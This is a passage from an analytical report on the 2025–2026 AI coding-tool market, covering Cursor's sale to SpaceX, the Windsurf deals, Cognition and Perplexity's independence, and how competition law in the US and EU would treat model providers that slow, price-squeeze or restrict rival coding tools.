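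This leaves Perplexity with subscribers and businesses that will pay for completed work, which explains its move to agents. Agents need stronger models than cited answers do, so as Perplexity earns more from Computer, it increasingly shares Cursor's problem of buying its most important input, the models, from companies that sell a competing agent.

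## Choosing between independence, a merger and a sale

A product company that buys its models from competitors can sell itself to one of them, as Cursor did, merge with another product company, as Windsurf did, or stay independent, as Cognition has. An owner with models and chips can cut the company's largest cost, but other model providers may stop treating the company as a neutral customer.

Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million a year and spends $60 million of it on models, which leaves $40 million. After a sale, the new owner's model does half the work at a third of the price. The model bill falls to $40 million, which leaves $60 million. If rival providers then withdraw their models and customers leave, the company is still better off than before as long as it loses less than a third of its business. This assumes the owner's model is good enough to do half the work.

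Customers and suppliers care about neutrality for different reasons. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, argued that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used. Suppliers worry that their models' answers will be used to train a competitor's model. IDC expects suppliers to look more closely at who owns a customer and what its traffic would be worth to that owner.

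### Windsurf in 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the purchase never closed. One reported obstacle was that Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot, had rights to OpenAI's technology, and Windsurf's founders did not want Microsoft to get Windsurf's technology too. OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired in July.

On 11 July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers. Google paid about $2.4 billion for the hires and a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology, but took no shares in the company. Cognition negotiated over the following weekend to buy the rest of Windsurf and announced the purchase on 14 July. It got the product, the brand, more than 350 business customers and $82 million in annualised revenue. Cognition did not disclose the price, which press reports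 put at about $250 million.

| Group | What it received, as far as is known |
|---|---|
| Founders and about 40 colleagues | Jobs at Google and about $1.2 billion in pay packages, much of it for the two founders |
| Investors | About $1.2 billion |
| The roughly 200 other staff | A payment from Cognition's purchase, with full credit for shares they had not yet earned |
| Customers | The same product under a new owner, with Claude restored |

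If the reported figures are right, Google's deal and Cognition's later purchase together came to about $2.65 billion, not far below OpenAI's offer. In an ordinary purchase, all shareholders are paid for their shares, but Google could choose whom to hire and reward. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that some recent recruits got nothing from Google's payment, so they depended on a second buyer for any payout. Three weeks after its purchase, Cognition laid off about 30 of the staff and offered the others nine months' pay to leave.

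Customers still had a working product, but the people who had designed it had left. In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a rival code editor that the team from Windsurf helped build.

### Cursor's sale to SpaceX in 2026

Cursor and SpaceX signed two contracts on 19 April 2026. One gave Cursor access to SpaceX's chips and set up joint work on models. The other gave SpaceX an exclusive option to buy the company. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* pointed out that the main decision may therefore have come nearly two months before the companies announced a merger.

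Cursor said it wanted to train better models but had been "bottlenecked by compute", according to eWeek's *SpaceX Strikes Potential $60B Deal to Acquire AI Startup Cursor*. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted to catch up with rivals in coding tools.

SpaceX gave investors more detailed reasons in June, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It said it wanted to own the chips, the models and the applications that use them, and expected Cursor to bring Grok to more developers. It also expected to improve Grok with data from Cursor, including developers' prompts, their repeated attempts and their decisions about how to structure software. The filing does not say that SpaceX would train on other providers' outputs. But suppliers could see from it that SpaceX valued Cursor partly as a source of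 training data, which makes OpenAI's worry about distillation two months later easier to understand.

#### The terms

The option agreement protected Cursor if SpaceX decided not to buy it. SpaceX would then owe Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services under the computing contract. It would owe the same amount if Cursor ended the agreement because SpaceX had seriously breached it. The $10 billion was nearly four times the $2.7 billion in cash that Cursor held at the end of its fiscal year, according to Fortune (2026). Windsurf lost most of its direct supply of Claude because of OpenAI's planned purchase, which then fell through, and there is no report that OpenAI compensated it.

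SpaceX used the option in June, a few days after listing its shares. SpaceX's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026) sets out an all-stock purchase at a fixed value:

```
shares issued = $60 billion / average SpaceX share price
                over the seven trading days before closing
```

At an average SpaceX share price of $150, Cursor's owners would receive 400 million shares, and at $200 they would receive 300 million. Either way, the shares would be worth $60 billion when the purchase closed. The owners would then share the same risk as other SpaceX shareholders, so a 20% fall in the share price would cost them $12 billion.

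Some employees who owned shares also signed "Revest Agreements". Benzinga said buyers commonly use such agreements to keep important staff, by making part of their payment depend on staying. A founder comparing offers therefore has reason to ask how much of the price the staff would have to earn again.

#### After the purchase

The purchase closed on 14 August, and Cursor became a wholly owned subsidiary. It brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue by the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a pace of about $4.6 billion a year. PitchBook (2026) had calculated in April that SpaceX was offering 30 times Cursor's run-rate revenue. By the autumn the same $60 billion was about 13 times annualized revenue, so the price looked much less extravagant, though these figures don't show whether Cursor was profitable.

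Cursor was still a modest part of SpaceX's AI business. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Cursor supplied 8% of that in the 48 days for which its revenue was counted.

SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. It also released a test version of a new window for managing agents, which no longer depends on the internals of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. 凤凰网 reported that a small team had used the product's own agents to finish the rewrite in weeks instead of months. Existing users kept the editor, their saved sessions and models from other companies. The terminal version can also import a developer's Claude Code settings and continue conversations started in Claude Code or Codex, so SpaceX is trying to win customers from two of its model suppliers.

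Ehsan thought the new name put Cursor's reputation for neutrality at risk. Two days after the renaming, OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models, so the name did not drive that supplier away. Customers have more reason to look at prices than at the name, because the new individual plans favour SpaceX's own models.

### Whether Cursor's founders sold from doubt or from strength

Ding argued that Cursor's founders sold because they did not believe enough in its future as an independent company. According to Ding, they had considered how Cursor might grow to be worth $100 billion but were not willing to bet on it. Anthropic was undercutting Cursor's prices, Composer was good but not among the best models, and open-weight models could not handle the hardest work. The remaining option was to find an owner that had chips but no successful coding agent of its own.

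The same facts can also be read as showing that the founders sold from a strong position. In the week they signed with SpaceX, Cursor was closing an investment round at a valuation of $50 billion, and investors wanted to put in more than it was raising. Ding agrees that the founders didn't have to sell, so the two readings differ mainly over what the founders expected to happen later.

Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash, which was a lot for a startup and enough to train several models of the size it was planning, but little for a company trying to match Anthropic's models. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, and Cursor's cash would have covered just over two months of that one contract.

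Both readings can be true. Suppose the founders thought Cursor would end up worth either $100 billion or $20 billion if it stayed independent.

```
expected value = p × $100 billion + (1 − p) × $20 billion
```

This equals $60 billion when *p*, the chance of the better outcome, is one half. Founders who put the chance at 40% would expect $52 billion and should sell, even if their business is growing and investors are eager. Cursor's founders took payment in shares, so they were also betting that SpaceX would do well. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told employees that the merger was "a big risk, or a big bet, that we're making", according to *SpaceX Confirms It Is Buying AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026).

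The evidence fits the view that the company negotiated while its position was strong because it doubted that the strength would last. A wish for more chips would explain the April partnership without any such doubt, but it explains the sale less well, because a company can rent chips without giving anyone the right to buy it. Neither explanation rests on documents that show what the founders thought.

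### Companies that stayed independent

Five days after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had also tried to buy Cognition (recounted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition*). Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, replied that the company was not for sale and had not been in talks. Both accounts could be accurate if Cognition turned down an approach from SpaceX before negotiations began.

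Cognition could refuse because investors were willing to fund it. They valued it at $26 billion in May 2026, and by August it was in early talks about a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to 财联社's *SpaceX持续瞄准AI编程赛道 据称曾洽谈再收购一家初创公司* (2026). Wu said that the $1 billion it raised in May allowed it to remain independent. At the May valuation, raising that money diluted existing owners by only about 4%. Cognition also has large customers such as Mercedes-Benz and GE Aerospace, which 财联社 thought were part of its appeal to SpaceX.

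SpaceX and Cognition were still discussing other ways to work together, possibly including the use of SpaceX's chips. A contract to use the chips could give Cognition some of what Cursor gained in April without giving SpaceX an option to buy Cognition. But Cognition would then depend on the owner of its closest competitor for computing.

The latest public revenue figures for independent companies come from different dates, so they do not show which company is ahead.

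| Company | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | About $155 million, mid-2025, including Windsurf | $26 billion, May 2026 | Several providers' models and its own SWE models |
| Perplexity | $1 billion, November 2026 | Over $30 billion under discussion, August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and others, partly through Microsoft, and its own Sonar models |
| Lovable | $200 million, November 2025 | $6.6 billion, December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |

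Lovable, a Swedish company, builds websites and apps from a customer's description. Ding cites Lovable and Replit, a browser-based coding service, as examples of companies that can survive by serving one kind of customer well. Many of Lovable's customers can't program, so they are less likely than professional developers to compare its price with Claude Code's.

Ding also predicted that Cursor's sale would make its competitors more willing to accept a powerful owner, and that every large product company would end up with one. Cognition, which has refused such an owner, is a counterexample so far. But it still buys models from companies that sell rival agents, and its independence depends partly on investors continuing to fund it.

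### Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX

Anthropic signed contracts in May 2026 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips in SpaceX's two Colossus data centres. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months. The payments would total roughly $45 billion if neither side left early. SpaceX told investors that after the first three months, either company could end the contracts on 90 days' notice. Later terms raised the payments and made January 2027 the earliest date for giving notice.

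Even at its original rate of $1.25 billion, the contract was worth more than three times as much to SpaceX as Cursor's sales, which were about $380 million per 30 days after the purchase. SpaceX therefore has little reason to drive Anthropic away to help Cursor, and Anthropic needs the chips. When OpenAI gave notice in August, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more capacity for Claude in Cursor and cited the existing partnership with SpaceX, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*.

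Google may have a similar reason to keep supplying Gemini. Gerut listed a reported deal with Google among the sources of SpaceX's AI revenue. OpenAI had no reported deal of this kind, and it was the only one of Cursor's three main outside providers to give notice. Three companies are too few to prove that the lack of a deal was the reason, especially since OpenAI had also spent years in conflict with Elon Musk.

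The contract also has a drawback for Cursor, because SpaceX can't use a chip to train and run models for Cursor while renting it to Anthropic. SpaceX said it had enough capacity for both and could take some back for its own use, but it also expected to sign more contracts with outside customers. A product company that sells itself mainly to get computing should ask for a guaranteed amount, because its new owner may earn more by renting the chips to a competitor.

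### When each choice has worked

Selling to a company with its own models has worked for Cursor because it could manage without OpenAI, the supplier that objected. OpenAI's models handled only a small share of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic and Google kept supplying theirs. Windsurf needed Claude more than Cursor needed OpenAI's models, and had to ration access to it after Anthropic objected to OpenAI's bid for Windsurf. Before signing a deal, a company should ask its main suppliers in writing whether they would keep supplying it under the new owner.

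The seller should also ask the buyer to agree to pay a fee if the purchase fails. If losing its main supplier would cost the seller $500,000 a month in profit and it would need six months to recover, a $3 million fee would cover the loss. If the buyer refuses, the seller bears the whole risk.

A merger between product companies has worked when it removed a model supplier's objection to serving one of them. Anthropic restored Windsurf's direct access to Claude two days after Cognition announced its purchase. But Cognition brought neither a large data centre nor a general model comparable to Claude, so Windsurf still had to buy its best models from competitors. Such a merger suits companies that need each other's customers or staff more than cheaper tokens.

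Deals in which a larger company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders have worked well for founders and investors. Such a deal worked for Windsurf's other staff only because Cognition agreed to buy the company within three days. Employees who join a startup partly for its shares can ask whether they would be paid in such a deal, since a contract clause that covers only a sale of the company might not apply.

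Independence has worked for companies that could raise money before they needed it, but none of the three in the table has yet had to survive a long period when investors wouldn't fund it. A company that wants to keep the choice open should be careful about exclusive options like Cursor's. It can rent computing for a fixed period and keep the right to talk to other buyers, even if that means paying more for the chips.

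## Judging whether a supplier's conduct harms competition

Competition law protects competition in a market rather than any particular competitor, so a model provider can badly damage a product company without breaking the law. Courts and authorities in the United States and the European Union follow roughly the same steps. They define the market, measure the supplier's power in it, identify the conduct, test whether it harms competition, and consider the supplier's justification. The two jurisdictions disagree most about which kinds of conduct can be unlawful.

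Suppose a provider receives half of what businesses spend on models for coding and also sells a coding agent. In March, its agent and a rival code editor that uses the same model through the API both get answers in about four seconds. By September, answers still take four seconds in the agent but twelve in the editor, and the editor has lost 15% of its business customers. Its developer complains to competition authorities in Washington and Brussels.

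### The market and the provider's power

Authorities often define a market by asking whether a company that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices by 5% or 10%. Suppose one company controlled every model good enough for serious coding and charged $100 for an amount of use that cost it $40 to supply. Raising the price to $110 would increase its profit on each sale from $60 to $70.

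```
share of sales it can afford to lose = $10 / $70 ≈ 14%
```

If more than 14% of sales would move to cheaper open-weight models, those models belong in the market too. The editor's maker would argue for a narrow market of strong coding models, in which the provider has half of sales, while the provider would argue for a market of all models, in which its share is smaller.

EU courts presume that a company with 50% of a market is dominant, though the company can rebut this. American courts usually require a larger share. In *Alcoa* (1945), a case about aluminium, Judge Learned Hand considered 90% enough for a monopoly, 60% doubtful and 33% too little.

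Actual shares are lower than the one in the example. Besanson puts Anthropic's share of businesses' model use through APIs at 32% in early 2026, ahead of OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Claude Code's 54% is a share of coding tools, not of the models that rival tools need. Anthropic's API share was about 12% in 2023, and a provider can cite such rapid change as evidence that its position isn't secure.

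### Refusals, worse service and low prices

The slowdown resembles the conduct alleged in *Trinko*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2004. The phone company Verizon had a legal duty to share its local network, and allegedly filled rivals' orders late to drive away their customers. The Court rejected the antitrust claim, holding that even a monopolist may usually choose whom it deals with, because forced sharing can discourage investment and judges are badly placed to set the terms.

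*Aspen Skiing* (1985) provides a narrow exception. The owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth and refused to sell that rival lift tickets, even at full retail price. The Court saw this as giving up profit to weaken a rival. The editor's case fits this exception better than the case of Verizon's rivals did, because the provider chose to sell API access, while a statute forced Verizon to share its network.

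The EU's Court of Justice also gives companies some freedom to refuse to supply others. Under *Bronner* (1998), a refusal breaks the law only if the input is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the company asking for it, and the supplier has no objective justification. The editor would probably lose under that test, because it can buy other models. But in *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court held that a dominant company can abuse its position by supplying rivals on unfair terms, even if they could manage without its input. In a 2025 case about Google's in-car system, Android Auto, the Court relaxed the *Bronner* test for platforms built for outside developers to use, which arguably include public APIs. In a complaint to the European Commission, the editor would therefore allege unfair supply terms rather than a refusal to supply.

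The provider might instead give the editor equal service but undercut its price. In *linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a margin squeeze isn't a separate violation. If the supplier has no duty to sell to its rivals, those rivals must show that its retail price is below its own costs and that it could later recover the losses. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice held that a squeeze can be an abuse even if neither the wholesale nor the retail price would be unlawful alone.

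In the earlier pricing example, if one user in five is heavy, a rival pays $216 for the tokens used by the average customer of a $200 plan, while the provider spends about $43 on computing. The provider's price is far above its computing cost, so an American claim would almost certainly fail. A European authority could still bring a case if the provider were dominant.

### Where the editor's case would succeed or fail

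The editor has to show that the slow answers harmed its business. Suppose half of its customers mostly used the slowed model and half used others. If it lost 25% of the first group and 5% of the second, the slowdown plausibly caused much of the damage. If it lost 15% of each, customers were probably leaving for another reason, such as price. A European authority would also examine whether other editors that were as efficient as the provider's own agent faced the same problem and could switch models without losing quality.

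The provider's most likely defence is a shortage of chips. Suppose the slowdown costs it $200,000 a month in API profit, but it earns $300,000 by using the freed chips for its own agent. The provider has given up no profit overall, so the *Aspen Skiing* exception doesn't apply and the American case probably fails. If the freed chips stand idle, the $200,000 loss is much harder to explain except as an attempt to weaken a rival.

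The European Commission would also consider the shortage, but it could examine how the provider divided its limited capacity among customers. Slowing every API customer equally is easier to defend than slowing only the customers that sell coding tools. Internal messages and capacity records would be the best evidence, but the editor's developer can't get them without the help of a court or a competition authority.

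On the facts given, the editor has a plausible case in Europe if the narrow market definition is accepted. It would probably lose in the United States, where the provider's 50% share is low for a monopoly and *Trinko* protects most decisions about service to rivals.

### Mergers, and deals that avoid merger review

Merger review doesn't require proof of misconduct, because the authority is predicting what the combined company would do. When a supplier buys a company that uses its product, the authority examines whether the supplier could cut off the acquired company's competitors, whether doing so would be profitable, and whether it would harm customers.

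The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) reviewed SpaceX's purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere. MLex's *SpaceX-Anysphere deal to be reviewed by Australia antitrust regulator* (2026) reported on 1 July that the ACCC wanted comments by 8 July. The ACCC's statement described both companies' coding tools and noted that Cursor offered a choice of models, including Grok. The deal therefore combined two competing tools, and also a model provider with its customer.

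The case against SpaceX's purchase of Cursor looks weak. SpaceX's own coding tool was small, and rival editors could do without Grok. SpaceX could remove other companies' models from Cursor, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all reach programmers through their own tools. The main threat to Cursor's users came from OpenAI, which was not part of the deal.

Since January 2026, companies have had to notify Australian authorities of purchases above set thresholds and wait for approval, according to the ACCC. The first stage takes 15 to 30 business days unless the authority extends it. Thirty business days from 1 July ended on 12 August, two days before SpaceX completed the purchase, which suggests the deal did not go to a longer second stage. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* confirms that the companies got regulatory approval on schedule but does not name the authorities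 that gave it.

The ACCC also reviewed OpenAI's plan to buy Ona, formerly Gitpod, whose platform lets businesses run and coordinate coding agents (MLex's *OpenAI-Ona deal sparks regulatory review in Australia* (2026)). The ACCC would want to know whether Ona's customers could keep running agents from OpenAI's rivals after the sale.

Most big technology purchases in the United States have gone through. The law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) found that AI deals in which a company secured an input, distribution or data had drawn limited in-depth review but no enforcement. But American authorities have become more willing to accept promises about future conduct. Boeing settled a case over its purchase of a parts maker partly by promising to keep supplying its rivals. An authority worried about a model provider's purchase could ask for a similar promise.

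Google's 2025 deal for Windsurf's leaders and technology shows how a company can avoid merger review. US notification rules cover purchases of shares and assets, and Goodwin explains that a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers often falls outside them. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition agencies, said in January 2026 that it was examining such deals. By July neither agency had challenged one. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has taken a broader view. In 2024 it treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff at the AI startup Inflection as a merger, then cleared it.

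In April 2026 the European Commission proposed merger guidelines that could both help and hurt model providers. The draft would normally protect purchases of startups and small research companies under certain conditions, including that the buyer is neither the largest company in the market nor a "gatekeeper" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Google is a gatekeeper, so it couldn't use this protection. The draft also covers mergers that would let a company make its products work less well with rivals' products, which is closer to the likely harm in coding than cutting rivals off completely.

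### What authorities have examined

Regulators began by studying the partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the AI developers to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that competitors lack. The staff didn't conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

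In 2023, the CMA published its first report on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. In an April 2024 update, it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. It was concerned that companies controlling important inputs might restrict access to protect themselves from competition, and proposed non-binding principles that included continuing access and fair dealing. The CMA also looked at the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships under merger law and found no grounds for a full investigation.

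The EU's Data Act has set binding rules on switching between cloud services since September 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a departing customer, must normally complete the move within 30 days, and may not charge for switching from January 2027. These rules would help the editor with slowed API access move its data elsewhere, but they would not require the provider to speed up its API or, as Constantin noted, to keep supplying a customer it wants to drop.

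#### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

The closest recent case involves Meta, which sells no major coding tool but owns WhatsApp, a messaging service through which AI companies want to reach users. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business API. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on the service. After the European Commission objected, Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission provisionally found the fee as harmful as the ban.

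On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until its investigation ended, or June 2029 at the latest. According to Goodwin, this was only the second such interim order under rules in force since 2004. The Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had refused access to infrastructure developed for outsiders and previously open to them. A dominant model provider that closed a public API to rival coding tools would face much the same argument. The Commission considers Meta dominant in messaging across Europe, but a model provider's power over coding would be much harder to establish.

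Even this unusually quick order came nearly five months after the ban took effect. Windsurf regained direct access to Claude in about six weeks, and OpenAI gave Cursor about two and a half months' notice. A product company could therefore lose all its customers before an authority helped it.

#### Google and Microsoft

The Commission is also using the Digital Markets Act to set rules for Google in advance. In April 2026 it published draft measures that would give rival AI assistants equally effective access to the Android features that Gemini uses. It also proposed that Google share anonymised search data with rivals, including chatbot providers. The law doesn't require the Commission to prove that each act harmed competition, but it covers only designated services. In its April review, the Commission left open whether to add generative AI as a category.

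In March 2026 the CMA accepted non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft to reduce the fees customers pay to move data out of their clouds. It also announced an investigation into whether Microsoft makes its business software more expensive to run on rival clouds. That conduct would resemble a model provider charging rival coding tools more than its own, but Goodwin lists no proceeding in the first half of 2026 about how a model provider supplies coding tools.

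### What customers gain and lose when model and product combine

A merger between a model provider and a product company can lower prices, because the two companies each add a markup when they are separate. Suppose a coding product attracts 10,000 customers if it is free and loses 1,000 for every dollar added to its monthly price. Running the model costs $2 per customer, and the product company has no other costs.

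| Arrangement | Product company pays | Customer pays | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, each setting its most profitable price | $6 | $8 | 2,000 |
| One combined company | The $2 running cost | $6 | 4,000 |
| Separate product company that finds a new model for $1 | $1 | $5.50 | 4,500 |

The combined company charges less and doubles the number of customers. But if it uses only its own model, its customers don't benefit when a cheaper model arrives. A separate company could switch to the cheaper model and charge $5.50.

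*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off in a two-period economic model. A developer sells its AI model to a product company, which has to spend money adapting it. With use, the product company learns how to adapt that particular model more cheaply. A second developer then offers a competing model. If the first developer and the product company merge, the fee between them disappears and they invest more in adaptation, but in the main version of the analysis they can no longer switch to the second developer's model.

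The merger raises the companies' joint profit and leaves customers better off when experience with one model is very valuable, but it can harm both the companies and their customers when that experience is less valuable. In coding, the experience may be less valuable than it used to be. In Liu and Han's experiments, described earlier, the strongest model solved about as many tasks in harnesses built by outsiders as in its maker's own. That weakens one argument for the merger, but not the argument about markups.

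Cursor has also avoided part of the loss in this model, because SpaceX still offers Claude, GPT and Gemini there. But Cursor's new individual plans favour SpaceX's and Cursor's own models. An authority assessing the purchase today would therefore find that customers still have a choice, but that outside models have become relatively more expensive to use.

### Besanson's proposal for equal treatment

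Besanson proposes rules for powerful model providers that would apply before anyone proved an abuse:

- **Equal service.** A provider could not give its own products materially better speed, reliability or limits than similar API customers get, and would publish response times and error rates.
- **Open routing.** When a provider's assistant chooses a tool for the user, the provider would keep a record of the tools available and its commercial ties to them. It could not systematically choose its own tool over a better one.
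- **Fair terms.** Prices and conditions would have to be reasonable and similar for similar customers, and the provider could not punish customers for using several suppliers.
- **Fair tiers of access.** A provider that kept its best model for selected customers would have to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need and explain what would have to happen before it released the model more widely.

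The first duty would cover the slowed editor directly. The editor also would not have to prove what the provider intended, because an outside auditor could compare response times.

These duties would apply only if customers depended heavily on the provider, the provider competed with them in several markets, switching was hard, and someone had demonstrated discrimination. Besanson says Google and OpenAI meet all four conditions. But the fourth requires a measured gap in service, and Besanson acknowledges that nobody has systematically measured one, instead using gaps calculated from the paper's own model. On the evidence Besanson presents, an authority should start with an audit and not impose the full set of duties yet.

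For Anthropic's coding business, Besanson recommends only monitoring. The paper's central estimate, that discrimination costs users and other companies $66 billion a year, includes nothing for that business. Besanson calls the figure an illustration, and its Google portion is inconsistent. Five billion users losing $12 each would lose $60 billion, but the paper gives $45 billion.

#### The argument against forced supply

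Critics of such duties can argue that several providers compete to sell coding models, so a provider that slows a product like GitHub Copilot risks sending its users to a competitor. Besanson partly agrees, and notes that software for routing requests among providers reduces the incentive to discriminate. But a coding company that switches among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still buys from a company with a rival agent. If all three favoured their own agents without an agreement, American law would offer little remedy. European authorities would have to prove that the three were dominant together, and such findings are rare.

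Critics also argue that a provider will spend less on models if it must share the benefits with rivals. Besanson partly accepts this and suggests allowing a difference in service of 0.10 to 0.15 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. This range, which isn't a calculated optimum, would also allow for measurement errors, since a provider's own tool and its API never work under exactly the same conditions.

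Xu and colleagues found that a rule forcing a developer to publish everything that helps others adapt its model can also do more harm than good. Without the rule, the developer may charge a low fee at first, because customers who gain experience with its model are likely to stay. If the rule makes switching too attractive, the developer stops trying to keep them and charges a higher fee from the start. Customers then do less with the model, and under some conditions this loss exceeds the later benefit of easier switching. The problem can disappear if customers' experience is also useful with other models.

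A provider could respond to an equal-service duty by raising API prices. Besanson's fair-terms duty is meant to prevent unequal pricing, but a regulator would have to decide which customers are similar and which prices are reasonable. Publishing response times and error rates would take less work and give regulators and customers evidence they now lack. This seems the better first step for coding, where switching is still fairly easy.

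### Safety as a reason to restrict access

Restricting a dangerous model can be justified even when it helps the provider's business. If a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, a customer may profit from using it while patients bear the risk, so the provider can't judge whether selling access is wise by what the customer is willing to pay. The provider also has less need to justify itself when a government orders the restriction, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

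Courts don't accept safety claims automatically. In *Hilti* (1991), the nail gun maker Hilti argued that it had discouraged customers from using rivals' nails because those nails were dangerous. An EU court rejected the defence, partly because Hilti had never asked the British safety authorities to act. In the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice accepted that a platform owner may refuse access that would compromise security, but the owner has to show a real risk.

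The table combines Besanson's conditions for a genuine safety restriction with other evidence that an authority could collect.

| Evidence | Suggests a real safety reason | Suggests a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The provider published the rule before any dispute | The rule appeared when a customer became a strong rival |
| Who gets access | Competitors with good safeguards are included | Only companies that don't compete are included |
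| The provider's own products | They follow the same limits | They use the restricted model for ordinary work |
| Milder measures | The provider tried monitoring, identity checks or a filtered version | It refused a customer's offer to accept them |
| Wider release | The provider published conditions for it | It gave no conditions |

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview does well on this test. Besanson estimated that about 95% of paying customers initially had no access, and that the best public Claude model was 25% to 40% less capable than Mythos on cybersecurity tests. That gap was large enough to need a justification. But Anthropic published its purpose, gave access to competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and promised a wider release once it had suitable safeguards. Besanson judged the restriction acceptable in April 2026, but recommended reassessing it at each new release.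 An authority would also want to know whether the engineers building Claude Code could use Mythos for ordinary programming.

OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra from Cursor is harder to judge. It came two weeks after a competitor bought Cursor, and OpenAI gave the buyer's past conduct as its main reason. The timing fits a commercial motive, but a provider can't sensibly assess a new owner before the purchase. OpenAI also feared distillation, which an authority should consider separately from the danger of cyberattacks because that concern was about OpenAI's property.

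The December agreement let Cursor offer Astra with stronger protections, which shows that the two companies could find a milder measure than refusal. Records of their talks would show who first proposed those protections and when. The safety argument for refusing would look much weaker if SpaceX offered them in August and OpenAI turned them down without a technical reason, but the refusal would look more like a reasonable precaution if SpaceX accepted them only in December.
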